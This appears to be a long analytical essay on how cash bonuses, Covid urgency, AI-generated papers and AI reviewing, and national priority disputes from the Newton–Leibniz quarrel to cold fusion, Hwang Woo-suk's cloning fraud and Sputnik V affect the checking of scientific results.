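Governments can raise the reward for a paper directly. According to Research Professional News, some Chinese universities have offered bonuses of up to $165,000 for a paper in *Nature* or *Science*. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) used *Science*'s records of research papers from 30 countries between 2000 and 2009 to study the effects of such policies. Eleven of the countries introduced a national policy to reward publication during that period. China, South Korea and Turkey paid cash bonuses, which in China could reach half a scientist's salary or more. Germany and Spain linked papers to pay or promotion, and the other six tied some university funding to publications. The study compared each country before and after its policy, adjusting for spending on university research and for trends that all the countries shared.

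In *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015) studied 611 retracted papers, most of them withdrawn for misconduct, and 2,226 corrected papers. They compared each with the papers printed just before and after it in the same journal, which removes differences between fields and between editors. Their country groups resemble those of Franzoni and colleagues, but include the United States among the countries that link papers to careers and Britain among those that link papers to university funding.

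| National incentive | Papers submitted to *Science* | Papers published in *Science* | Likelihood of retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 46% more | No clear change | Higher or no clear difference |
| Pay and promotion | 12% more | 34% more | No clear difference, or slightly lower |
| University funding | 24% more | No clear change | Lower or no clear difference |

Where the last column has two answers, the result depends on which author Fanelli and colleagues used to assign a paper to a country. The link with cash bonuses is statistically significant when they use the last author, usually the head of the laboratory, but disappears when they use the first.

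Cash bonuses were associated with many more submissions to *Science*, with no sign that more papers were accepted. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) reported that bonuses "drive up submission rates but have no effect on publication success". The data don't establish either claim. Franzoni and colleagues say that they cannot test for causes, and other reforms may have arrived along with the bonuses. When they adjusted for each country's total output of papers, the estimated rise in submissions fell from 46 percent to about 28 percent. Only three countries paid cash, so the estimate for published papers is also very imprecise, and is consistent with anything from a fall of almost half to a rise of three-quarters.

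Still, the extra submissions take up editors' and reviewers' time. Over the decade, yearly submissions to *Science* from all countries rose from 7,895 to 12,564, while the journal kept publishing about 800 papers a year. If a national bonus scheme sends more papers to a journal, it also takes time from editors and reviewers in countries that pay no bonuses. One country's policy can therefore weaken checking in another, even if the two are not racing.

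Countries that made careers or university budgets depend on papers had no more retractions than others, and perhaps fewer. Highly productive authors and those who published in prominent journals were also less likely to have a paper retracted. Fanelli and colleagues conclude that cash bonuses may encourage misconduct but that other pressures to publish do not. They acknowledge that they have too few countries to separate the effect of bonuses from that of culture or misconduct rules. China and South Korea, for example, also have the kind of hierarchical universities that some scholars blame for misconduct.

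Most retractions are for fabrication and plagiarism. Journals don't retract a protein structure because its resolution is 3 ångströms instead of 2.5, so rushed work could become common without affecting these figures. Retractions also depend on someone looking for problems. *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (2013) argues that *Science* and other journals may withdraw more papers because they have become stricter, and it found no evidence that recorded fraud was rising among scientists with US federal funding.

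Researchers can avoid relying on journals' decisions by searching published papers for duplicated images, a common trace of manipulation. *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis* (Fanelli, Costas and colleagues, 2018) did this and again found a link between such duplication and cash bonuses, but no clear link with pressure to publish. A later study, *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?* (2022), matched 293 papers containing duplicated images with clean ones. Among the papers whose duplications looked deliberate, it found only a weak link with the rank of the first author's institution. It mainly concerns authors and institutions, so it does little to settle whether national bonuses matter.

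In February 2020 China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers and to rely less on paper counts when judging researchers. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers, most of them with an author in China and many published after the ban. That November the education ministry ordered universities to review their retracted papers. Much of the surge reflects better detection, because Hindawi had begun to hunt for the work of paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers. Some buyers also wanted papers for promotion, an incentive that remained after the cash bonuses ended. The retractions suggest that cash was not the only cause of bad papers, but they can't show how many there would have been if the bonuses had continued.

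### Sudden speed during Covid-19

Serge Horbach (2020), in *Pandemic Publishing*, examined 669 articles in 14 medical journals and found that papers about Covid went from submission to publication in 49 percent less time than usual, mostly because peer review was shorter. Papers on other subjects in the same journals were published no faster than before, so the speedup was a response to the disease.

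*Methodological Quality of COVID-19 Clinical Research* (Jung et al., 2021) compared 686 clinical papers about Covid with older papers from the same journals. The median time to acceptance was 13 days for the Covid papers and 110 days for the older ones, and the Covid papers scored lower on standard quality scales in every type of study. Faster review did not necessarily cause the lower scores, because doctors facing a new disease had little time to organise good studies, and many papers were probably weaker before they reached an editor. Editors also had good reason to accept less certain evidence, since delay could lead to deaths.

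In the best-known failure, *The Lancet* published a study in May 2020 that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The study claimed to use the records of 96,000 patients, supplied by a small company called Surgisphere. The World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug. Outside scientists soon pointed out implausible numbers, the company refused to give auditors the full data, and the journal retracted the paper 13 days after publication. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another study that used the company's data on the same day. Readers found the problem within days, after reviewers at both journals had missed it, in large part because so many people were reading. Retraction rates are therefore a poor way to compare Covid papers with others, since an equally bad paper on an obscure disease might stand for years.

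Hill and Stein give the example of AstraZeneca's vaccine trial, in which some volunteers accidentally received half a dose, probably because of the extreme time pressure. Nobody could correct this error by reanalysing the data, and a clear answer would have required new volunteers.

Covid does not isolate the effect of national competition on research, since scientists everywhere also hurried because people were dying. Governments competed openly over vaccines, but vaccines had to pass regulators as well as journals. The disease reached almost every country within a few months, so there is no calm country to compare with the rest. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to compare papers on the same question from countries whose governments cared about winning to different degrees. Horbach compared papers by subject and date, and Jung and colleagues compared Covid papers with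 older ones, so neither study can make that comparison.

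## Journals, reviewers and laboratories since AI began producing research

The rush of Covid papers ended with the emergency, but the current rise in submissions has no such end point and extends well beyond medicine. Elsevier received more than 4.2 million submissions in 2025 and more than 4.6 million in the twelve months to June 2026, according to *Scientific, Technical & Medical* (2026), an investor presentation by its parent company, RELX. The two periods end only half a year apart, so submissions are still growing by roughly 20 percent a year. Springer Nature received 3.1 million in 2025.

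Elsevier published more than 800,000 articles in the year to June 2026, about one for every six submissions. In 2025 the number it published grew by 10 percent while submissions grew by more than 20 percent, according to results commentary on the investor website Stock Alarm, so editors handled about 9 percent more manuscripts for each article they published. Some of these manuscripts are the same paper counted twice, because scientists usually send a rejected paper to another journal. A higher rejection rate therefore raises submission totals even if nobody writes more papers.

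Elsevier has more than 1.9 million reviewers and uses at least two for each article. Its published articles therefore need about 1.6 million reviews a year, less than one per reviewer. Reviewers also read papers that editors then reject, and the amount of this extra work depends on how many of the other 3.8 million submissions are sent for review. RELX also reports that peer review leads to changes in 94 percent of Elsevier's articles, so reviewers evidently still have some effect, though a change may be as small as an added reference.

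Achim cites data from a major submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled, while the share that scientists accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024. An editor who needs one reviewer now has to ask four or five people instead of two or three. Because the rise in invitations offset the fall in the acceptance rate, these figures imply that scientists agreed to do roughly as many reviews in 2024 as in 2018, even though the number of papers grew.

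The reluctance to review is older than generative AI. At ecology journals, willingness to review began declining long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

### More papers from the same scientists

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints to estimate how much AI adds to one scientist's output. The preprints were posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, and SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

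Few authors say whether they used AI, so Kusumegi and colleagues looked for signs of it in abstracts. They measured how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023, which people had almost certainly written unaided, and in versions of those abstracts rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. If a later abstract's word choice resembled the rewritten set, they flagged it as probably written or edited with a language model. They counted each scientist as an adopter from the month of her first flagged paper, and compared her output before and after with that of similar scientists who had not adopted AI. They left out research on AI itself, which was growing quickly for other reasons.

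AI adoption was associated with 36 percent more papers on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN. The range of 24 to 89 percent that Achim cites comes from grouping scientists by name and institution. Those with Asian names working in Asia posted 43 percent more papers on arXiv and 89 percent more on the other two servers. Those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries posted 24 to 46 percent more. The most likely reason is that AI makes writing in a second language much less work, so some of the extra papers may be good research that the language barrier had held back.

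The increase may not all be due to AI. A scientist in a productive year writes more papers, which makes the detector more likely to flag at least one of them. The method also misses authors who heavily edit what the model wrote. But the effect may now be larger, because the data end in June 2024 and later models can do far more of the work.

Kusumegi and colleagues also scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the preprint had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They found the reversal that Achim's paper mentions, in which complex writing went with a better chance of publication for unaided authors and a worse one for those who used AI. Fluent prose used to take time and a command of the subject, but weak and strong authors alike can now produce it with a language model.

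Publication in a journal is a crude measure of quality, especially for preprints only a few months old. The team therefore repeated the test on 7,243 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, using referees' scores, and found the same reversal. But referees may have recognised the style and marked it down regardless of the quality of the research. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose will rely more on an author's reputation. That would further disadvantage unknown laboratories, which already get less credit than famous ones when they win a race.

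These figures allow a rough estimate of AI's share of the growth in submissions. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a survey in which 58 percent of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37 percent in 2024. If each new user's output rose by 36 percent, the figure for arXiv, total output would grow by about 7 percent. RELX estimates that the number of researchers worldwide is growing by 5 percent a year. Together these give 12 percent growth, compared with the actual 14 percent for arXiv submissions. Using the larger gains on bioRxiv and SSRN would give about 15 percent, compared with Elsevier's actual 20 percent. By this estimate, AI accounts for about half of the recent growth, and the rest comes from older causes such as a larger workforce and repeated submissions. The estimate probably overstates AI's share, because it assumes that AI caused the whole increase among adopters and that everyone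 who uses AI tools writes more papers because of them.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of national pressure. The publishers' totals combine authors from every country, whether or not those countries are competing. The gap between Asian and English-speaking scientists comes closest to a comparison of countries, but language probably explains it better than policy does. Universities in different countries also reward publication differently, and Kusumegi and colleagues did not separate that effect from the effect of language.

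### AI as a reviewer

Language models might also make up for the lost reviewing time. AI conferences have tried this on the largest scale, because they receive thousands of papers on the same day. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (2025), by Nitya Thakkar, James Zou and colleagues, describes the randomised trial they ran at ICLR in 2025. A group of language models read reviews and sent the reviewers private suggestions about vague comments, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, which the reviewers could ignore. More than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews were eligible for this feedback.

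Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27 percent revised their reviews, adding an average of 80 words. Researchers who did not know which version was which judged the revised reviews more informative. Reviewers selected for feedback also had longer discussions with authors. The trial shows that AI can help reviewers explain themselves, but it did not measure whether they caught more mistakes. Reviewers who act on suggestions presumably also spend more time on each paper.

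The AAAI conference, another large AI meeting, went further for 2026 by adding one AI review, labelled as such, to the human reviews of every paper that went to full review. The system covered about 23,000 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred its reviews to human ones for technical accuracy, but there was no control group. Authors can say whether a review was helpful, but they are poor judges of whether it missed an error they had also missed.

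Many reviewers use AI outside any trial. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text in reviews at several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, later concluded that 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. Detectors make mistakes, and the company benefits from concern about the problem. But if even half of those reviews were written entirely by AI, the number of completed reviews overstates how much expert time papers receive.

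AI can also find real errors. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of Google's models found a fatal error in a preprint that claimed a breakthrough in cryptography, a way to produce very short proofs that a computation was done correctly. The preprint's definition required a property to hold perfectly, but its construction guaranteed the property only with very high probability. Human readers had at first overlooked the mismatch. A simple request for a review usually produced superficial comments. The model did better when the researchers told it to write a review, check its own criticism for invented faults, and then try again.

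An expert can quickly check a flaw like this once somebody has pointed to it, so a false alarm wastes only a little time. A favourable report from an AI reviewer is much harder to confirm, because the expert would have to search the whole paper for anything the model had missed. AI therefore helps more with checking when people use it to look for errors than when they use it to approve papers. Authors can also manipulate its approval. In an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, cited by You and colleagues, an AI assistant helped authors complete a checklist of good practice. Compliance improved, but authors could satisfy the assistant by making up justifications.

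### Why two models are not two witnesses

AI models trained on much the same text by much the same methods will tend to overlook the same errors, so a second model's review of a paper adds less than an independent review would. Suppose that one model misses 30 of 100 wrong claims. If a second model is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, it will miss 30 percent of those 30, and 9 wrong claims will pass both reviews. But if it misses 24 of the 30, a journal that assumed the reviews were independent will let through almost three times as many errors as it expected.

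In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues tested whether more than 350 language models make the same mistakes. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Better models should miss fewer errors, but different models may still miss the same ones.

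*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a paper on scientific judgement, holds that agreement among AI models is not independent verification. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, make a similar point about circular reasoning. If an AI system proposes a claim, uses it to interpret some data and then cites the interpretation in support of the claim, it has added no new evidence. Running the code, repeating the measurement or checking a proof in Lean is a better test, because each can fail for reasons unrelated to how a language model was trained.

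Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for checking that has not been done. An unchecked idea does no harm while everyone treats it as a guess. The debt starts when a scientist builds on the idea, for example by designing an experiment around it. Every later step then depends on it, and a mistake becomes harder to trace. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that research groups map which claims depend on which and name the person who must check each one before the work proceeds. The map would take time to maintain, and AI could draft it, but the people named would still have to do the checking.

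### Ideas waiting for a laboratory

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech group, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and provides the best recent evidence on how much checking scientists do. Those who reported that AI saved them time overall put the saving at just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), and they spent most of it on more research.

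Scientists spend some of the time they save with AI checking what it produced. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89 percent of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on this, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. The figures suggest that most scientists do not simply accept what AI gives them, but they cover authors' checks of their own work before anyone else sees it, not independent checks.

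*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more expertise. The messages don't show whether the scientists checked the remaining answers elsewhere, simply trusted them, or had no need to check them.

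In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41 percent of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said the main obstacle to their work had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that experiments or data collection were the main obstacle for nearly a quarter of all respondents, and for about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. To find out whether a predicted protein works, for instance, a biologist has to make it and put it in a living cell.

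A longer backlog does not necessarily mean weaker checking. A laboratory is better off with more good ideas than it can test than with too few, because it can choose the best. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses. About half of the respondents said that AI encouraged them towards safer projects, so some of the queue may be modest ideas that were easy to think of. The backlog becomes dangerous if scientists publish the untested ideas as findings, or if funders count them as discoveries.

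The survey has other weaknesses. Its scientists came from online panels, which may attract people who already use AI a lot, and they estimated their own savings. Google sells the kind of product the study assesses, although the findings about checking are not flattering to it. The survey covers only two countries, both rich and both promoting AI research, so it cannot show whether national ambition makes scientists check less. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) nonetheless treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

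### Claims that no program could check

In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues in Berkeley, California, described a robot laboratory called the A-Lab in *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials*, published in *Nature*. Software chose recipes for compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays. The team reported that the laboratory made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted over 17 days.

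X-rays scatter from a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's software compared each measured pattern with the one calculated for the predicted compound. It counted a synthesis as a success if that compound made up more than half of the product, and no person had to inspect the result.

Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the matches. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), he, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and several colleagues examined all the claimed successes and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the automatic matches were poor, but the most common problem was that the calculations assumed each kind of atom occupies its own set of positions in the crystal. In real materials, two similar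 metals often share the same positions at random. The critics argued that about two-thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials of this disordered kind.

Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The critics did not dispute that the robots had made materials largely without help, but disagreed about what those materials were. A checker is a poor safeguard when it shares the assumptions of the system it checks. The program that predicted the compounds and the program that identified them both relied on ordered crystal structures, so the second could not correct the first. Referees at *Nature* also missed the problem. Solid-state chemists found it after publication, and their full analysis came out more than three months after the paper,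 which had reported 17 days of laboratory work.

The A-Lab draws on far more predictions than any laboratory could test. In a companion paper in the same issue of *Nature*, researchers at Google DeepMind reported about 380,000 new crystals that they predicted to be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. At its pace of 58 attempts in 17 days, the A-Lab would need about 300 years to try all 380,000, not counting the time to check its conclusions by hand.

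In the economics paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported what happened when a large American company gave an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. Well-known economists praised the work. The paper did not name the company and the data were private, so readers could follow the statistics but could not check where the numbers came from.

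The paper still spread quickly. Google DeepMind's essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) linked to it that November and urged policymakers to speed up the use of AI in science, noting that no country yet had a comprehensive strategy. In January 2025 a computer scientist raised doubts about the study, and MIT began a confidential review. On 16 May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and called for the paper to be withdrawn, which arXiv then did. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which had discussed the study only two weeks earlier, now opens with an editor's note about MIT's statement.

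A person wrote this paper, and MIT's findings would have been just as serious if its subject had been steel. The focus on AI increased demand for the results, because companies, journalists and officials wanted to know whether AI speeds up discovery and this was the first study that appeared to measure it inside a working laboratory. The question is still largely open, since Codreanu and colleagues measured hours and opinions rather than discoveries.

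Nothing suggests that a government hurried Toner-Rodgers or the A-Lab's team, so the two cases do not show how national pressure affects researchers. But they suggest that unchecked claims about AI's success could influence officials who are deciding how hard to compete.

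## National priority disputes in science, from calculus to Covid vaccines

The effect of national rivalry on checking is easier to see in disputes where a country's reputation was openly at stake and most of the facts are now known. In some of the five cases below, a government wanted to win, while in others scientists or their universities made the dispute a national one, sometimes only after they had announced the discovery.

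### A committee of Newton's friends

Isaac Newton developed his version of calculus, the mathematics of continuous change, in the 1660s but published almost nothing about it for decades. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published his own first, in 1684. Nobody doubted that the mathematics worked, so the dispute was only about credit. John Keill, one of Newton's supporters, in effect accused Leibniz of plagiarism, and Leibniz complained to the Royal Society. According to an old biography on The Newton Project's website, the Society accepted Keill's explanation. Leibniz then called Keill an upstart and asked the Society to silence him, and it appointed a committee.

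Newton, the Society's president, picked supporters for the committee and wrote its verdict himself, according to the website History of Information. The committee worked from letters and papers in England, did not hear Leibniz, and found for Newton. Newton later called it "a numerous Committee of gentlemen of different nations", but *On a Point Connected with the Dispute between Keil and Leibnitz*, a paper in the Society's journal, shows that the Society first appointed six men and then added five, only two of them foreigners. The two were the Prussian minister and the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, a friend of Newton's who lived in London. De Moivre joined on 17 April 1712, a week before the committee delivered its three-page verdict, the *Report of the committee of the Royall Society*.

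Newton's side stressed that Leibniz had copied parts of an unpublished Newton manuscript in 1676. Leibniz's private notes, which scholars published in the nineteenth century, show that he already had the main ideas and much of the notation in the autumn of 1675. Historians now agree that the two men discovered calculus independently. The notes existed in 1712, and a committee that wanted to hear both sides could have asked for them.

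The Swiss mathematician Johann Bernoulli was one of the few outsiders qualified to challenge the verdict, and he did so in a private letter. Leibniz circulated the letter and later named Bernoulli as its author, but Bernoulli told Newton he had not written it.

The British state had little to do with the calculus dispute. Leibniz's employer, the Elector of Hanover, was in line for the British throne and took it in 1714, so ministers in London had no obvious reason to want Leibniz disgraced. The national feeling came from the mathematicians. Those in Britain kept using Newton's notation for about a century afterwards, which probably cut them off from some of the best work on the Continent.

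### Cold fusion

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, told a press conference that they had achieved it at room temperature in a jar by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. The paper they had sent to a journal twelve days earlier had not yet appeared.

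Their rival was Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young University, also in Utah, who was looking for a much weaker version of the effect and was about to present his results. According to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, the two groups agreed to mail papers to *Nature* together on 24 March. The day before, Jones found out that Pons and Fleischmann had already sent theirs. He took this as a breach and mailed his own paper a day later. When *Nature*'s editor asked Pons and Fleischmann for more details, they replied that they were too busy and withdrew the paper. The rush therefore began between two universities in the same state. It also had a commercial side, since Pons later told Congress that the University of Utah had taken out patents on the process.

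Other scientists had so little information that some estimated the size of the apparatus from newspaper photographs. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a team of nearly 40 began each day by reviewing the latest rumours.

On 6 April 1989, within two weeks of the cold fusion announcement, a subcommittee of the House of Representatives voted to move $5 million from conventional fusion research to cold fusion. *Recent Developments in Fusion Energy Research* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 1989) records the full committee's hearing on 26 April, at which the University of Utah sought federal money for a cold fusion institute. Its consultant, Ira Magaziner, told the members that he wouldn't recognise a fusion reaction if he were staring at one, and spoke instead about competition with Japan. He listed American inventions, from the colour television to the memory chip,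 that foreign companies now manufactured, and said that officials in Tokyo were already planning a joint programme on cold fusion. He said the Japanese and Europeans began developing products before anyone had proven the basic science, and that Americans would start far behind if they chose to "dawdle and wait until the science is proven".

Magaziner also estimated that if the claim turned out to be false after a year, the country might lose a couple of million dollars, but if it was true and Americans had waited, they might lose an industry worth billions. He equated waiting with giving up, but testing the claim was going to take weeks or months, so waiting would have lost only a few months' lead. His figures were a good argument for paying other laboratories to repeat the experiment, but a much weaker one for building a development centre.

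Some members were uneasy. James Scheuer of New York said there was a feeling that the wish to protect profits had counted for more than normal peer review. But Dana Rohrabacher of California asked whether scientists who depended on large government grants were too closed-minded to accept the discovery, which put the experts best able to check the claim under suspicion of having a motive to reject it.

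Physicists quickly rejected the Utah group's claim of cold fusion anyway. At the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore in early May, they examined the group's measurements of gamma rays, which were supposed to reveal neutrons from fusion. *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (American Physical Society, 1989) lists the errors. The peak in the data was narrower than the instrument could have produced, a bump that should have accompanied it was missing, and the calculated rate of neutrons was 40 times too high. The full House committee refused to move the $5 million. By July, a panel of advisers to the Energy Department had found no convincing evidence and opposed any special programme, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*.

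The panel repeated this in its final report in November. Where experimenters had found any neutrons, there were about a trillion times too few to explain the heat. One of the panel's chairmen, the physicist Norman Ramsey, insisted on a preamble admitting that nobody could yet disprove every claim. The department reviewed the subject again in 2004 at the request of scientists still working on it, and its *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (Department of Energy, 2004) reached much the same conclusion.

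During its deliberations, the 1989 panel estimated that the search had cost about $30 million in the United States, much of it spent on the refutation. The apparatus was simple enough for a first-year chemistry laboratory, so hundreds of groups could try the experiment, and most of them had no stake in Utah's success.

### Written rules for new elements

An element is defined by the number of protons in its nucleus. Physicists make the heaviest elements by firing nuclei at a target in the hope that two will fuse. They may get only a few atoms, which can decay in seconds or less, and impurities in the target can produce decays that look much the same. For years, laboratories at Berkeley in California and Dubna in the Soviet Union disputed who had first made elements 104 and 105. A laboratory at Darmstadt in West Germany later joined the competition.

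In 1974 the international unions of chemists and physicists appointed three Americans, three Soviets and three people from other countries to settle the dispute, but the group never met. In the 1980s the unions tried again with the Transfermium Working Group, named after the elements heavier than fermium. They chose its nine members only from countries without a major laboratory in the field, though two came from Poland and Czechoslovakia, which belonged to the international institute at Dubna.

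The Transfermium Working Group visited all three laboratories, tested draft rules on old, undisputed cases, and asked the laboratories to comment. It judged the rival claims only after publishing the rules in *Criteria that must be satisfied for the discovery of a new chemical element* (1991).

Under these rules, discovering an element requires an experiment that shows "beyond reasonable doubt" that a nucleus with a new number of protons exists. The nucleus must last at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, roughly the time it needs to pick up electrons and so have any chemistry. The group also distinguished properties that describe a nucleus from those that identify it. A half-life describes a nucleus but can rarely show how many protons it has, whereas its X-rays and decay products can. If an unknown nucleus emits an alpha particle, which carries away two protons, and becomes a known nucleus with 104, it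 must have started with 106.

The group wanted a second laboratory to confirm each claim, preferably by a different technique, because repeating the same procedure with the same material could easily repeat the same hidden mistake. It would waive this requirement only if the data left no reasonable doubt and a repeat would be an unreasonable burden. If one laboratory had seen the first signs of an element and another had completed the proof, the group would describe each one's contribution and divide the credit.

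The rivalry was only one reason for the stricter standards, which the group attributed partly to better instruments and computers. The rules did not end the quarrel. When the group applied them in the Transfermium Working Group's *Discovery of the Transfermium Elements* (1993), Berkeley's scientists protested that the group had left out important evidence and included too few chemists, and arguments over the elements' names lasted until 1997. Later panels still used the criteria. One recognised Darmstadt's claim to element 111 in *On the Claims for Discovery of Elements 110, 111, 112, 114, 116, and 118*, but did not recognise the claims to elements 112, 114 and 116, despite good data, until there was more evidence.

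A false claim from Berkeley had meanwhile shown why discoveries needed independent confirmation. In 1999 a team there announced in *Physical Review Letters* that it had made element 118. Laboratories in Germany, France and Japan could not reproduce the result, and then neither could Berkeley. Colleagues checked the original data files and could not find the decays that the paper described. The team withdrew the claim in 2001. The laboratory later dismissed Victor Ninov, the physicist who had analysed the data, after an investigation concluded that he had fabricated the evidence, which he denied. His co-authors had relied on his analysis without checking the raw files. The journal's referees had passed the paper, but the international chemistry and physics unions had never recognised the discovery. Scientists at Dubna, working with Americans from the Livermore laboratory, eventually made element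 118 by a different reaction.

The criteria have since changed. *On the discovery of new elements* (Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2018) reviewed them for the unions, and this time scientists from the competing laboratories did the drafting. According to Innovations Report's *Criteria for the Addition of Superheavy Chemical Elements to the Periodic Table*, if more than one team has a legitimate claim, priority now goes to the first to submit a paper to a recognised journal, although a later team may still share the credit. The group of 1991 had called it absurd to give absolute priority to a team that happened to submit first. Using the submission date protects teams from slow referees, but it could also encourage them to submit before they have tested their results enough.

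### Hwang Woo-suk's stem cells

In February 2004 Hwang Woo-suk, a biologist at Seoul National University, announced that his team had cloned 30 human embryos and derived a line of stem cells from one of them, according to EBSCO's *Scientist Is Indicted for Faking His Research on Creating Stem Cells*. Doctors hoped that stem cells carrying a patient's own DNA could repair damaged tissue, and laboratories in Britain and the United States were also trying to make them. In 2005 Hwang reported 11 more lines, this time made with DNA from patients. Both papers appeared in *Science*.

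South Korea's government named Hwang Woo-suk the country's first "supreme scientist". According to *Researcher Faked Evidence of Human Cloning, Koreans Report* (The New York Times, 2006), a postage stamp celebrated his promise to make paralysed people walk.

Hwang's fame made it risky to question him. When *PD Su-cheop*, an investigative television programme, raised doubts about his work in late 2005, viewers were furious, advertisers withdrew and the network suspended the programme. Korean scientists on an online forum kept examining his work and pointed out that photographs of supposedly different cell lines were identical. On 15 December Roh Sung-il, a co-author, told Korean media that Hwang had fabricated key parts of the 2005 paper, as Bioethics Today's *Seoul National University* reported at the time.

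Hwang's university was already investigating. Eight days later, according to McCook's *Hwang faked results, says panel*, its panel announced that only two of the 11 lines had existed when he submitted the paper. In January 2006 the panel reported that the DNA of the 2004 cell line did not match the supposed donor's. It found fabricated evidence in all of his papers on human cloning, although the Los Angeles Times' *S. Korean Created No Human Stem Cells* noted that his cloned dog, Snuppy, appeared to be genuine.

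The decisive test was a routine DNA comparison. Referees at *Science* had also seen DNA results, but Hwang's team had supplied them, and no outsider had tested the cells before publication. Few laboratories could repeat the experiment because it needed large numbers of human eggs.

National pressure affected Hwang's critics, who risked looking unpatriotic, but there is no evidence that it made him cheat. The people who exposed him were mostly Koreans, including a co-author and his employer, so national prestige only delayed the truth, though the 2004 paper stood for nearly two years.

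### Vaccines in 2020

On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had registered a coronavirus vaccine "for the first time in the world", as quoted in Kun.uz's *Putin says Russia registered first coronavirus vaccine in the world* (2020). The vaccine's name, Sputnik V, recalled the Soviet satellite of 1957. The early trials had enrolled 76 people, according to *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines*.

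Even if none of the 76 participants had a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions could still be as high as 4 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If none of 20,000 vaccinated people had one, the upper limit would fall to about one in 6,700. The small trials also could not show whether the vaccine prevented disease, because that requires comparing thousands of people who got it with others who got a placebo. The large trial began on 7 September, almost four weeks after registration, according to *The Current Status and Challenges in the Development of Vaccines and Drugs*. Svetlana Zavidova, who led Russia's Association of Clinical Trials Organizations, called the registration a political decision that would let Putin claim to be first, as quoted in Manila Bulletin's *Putin approves use of first COVID-19 vaccine, Russia names it Sputnik V* (2020).

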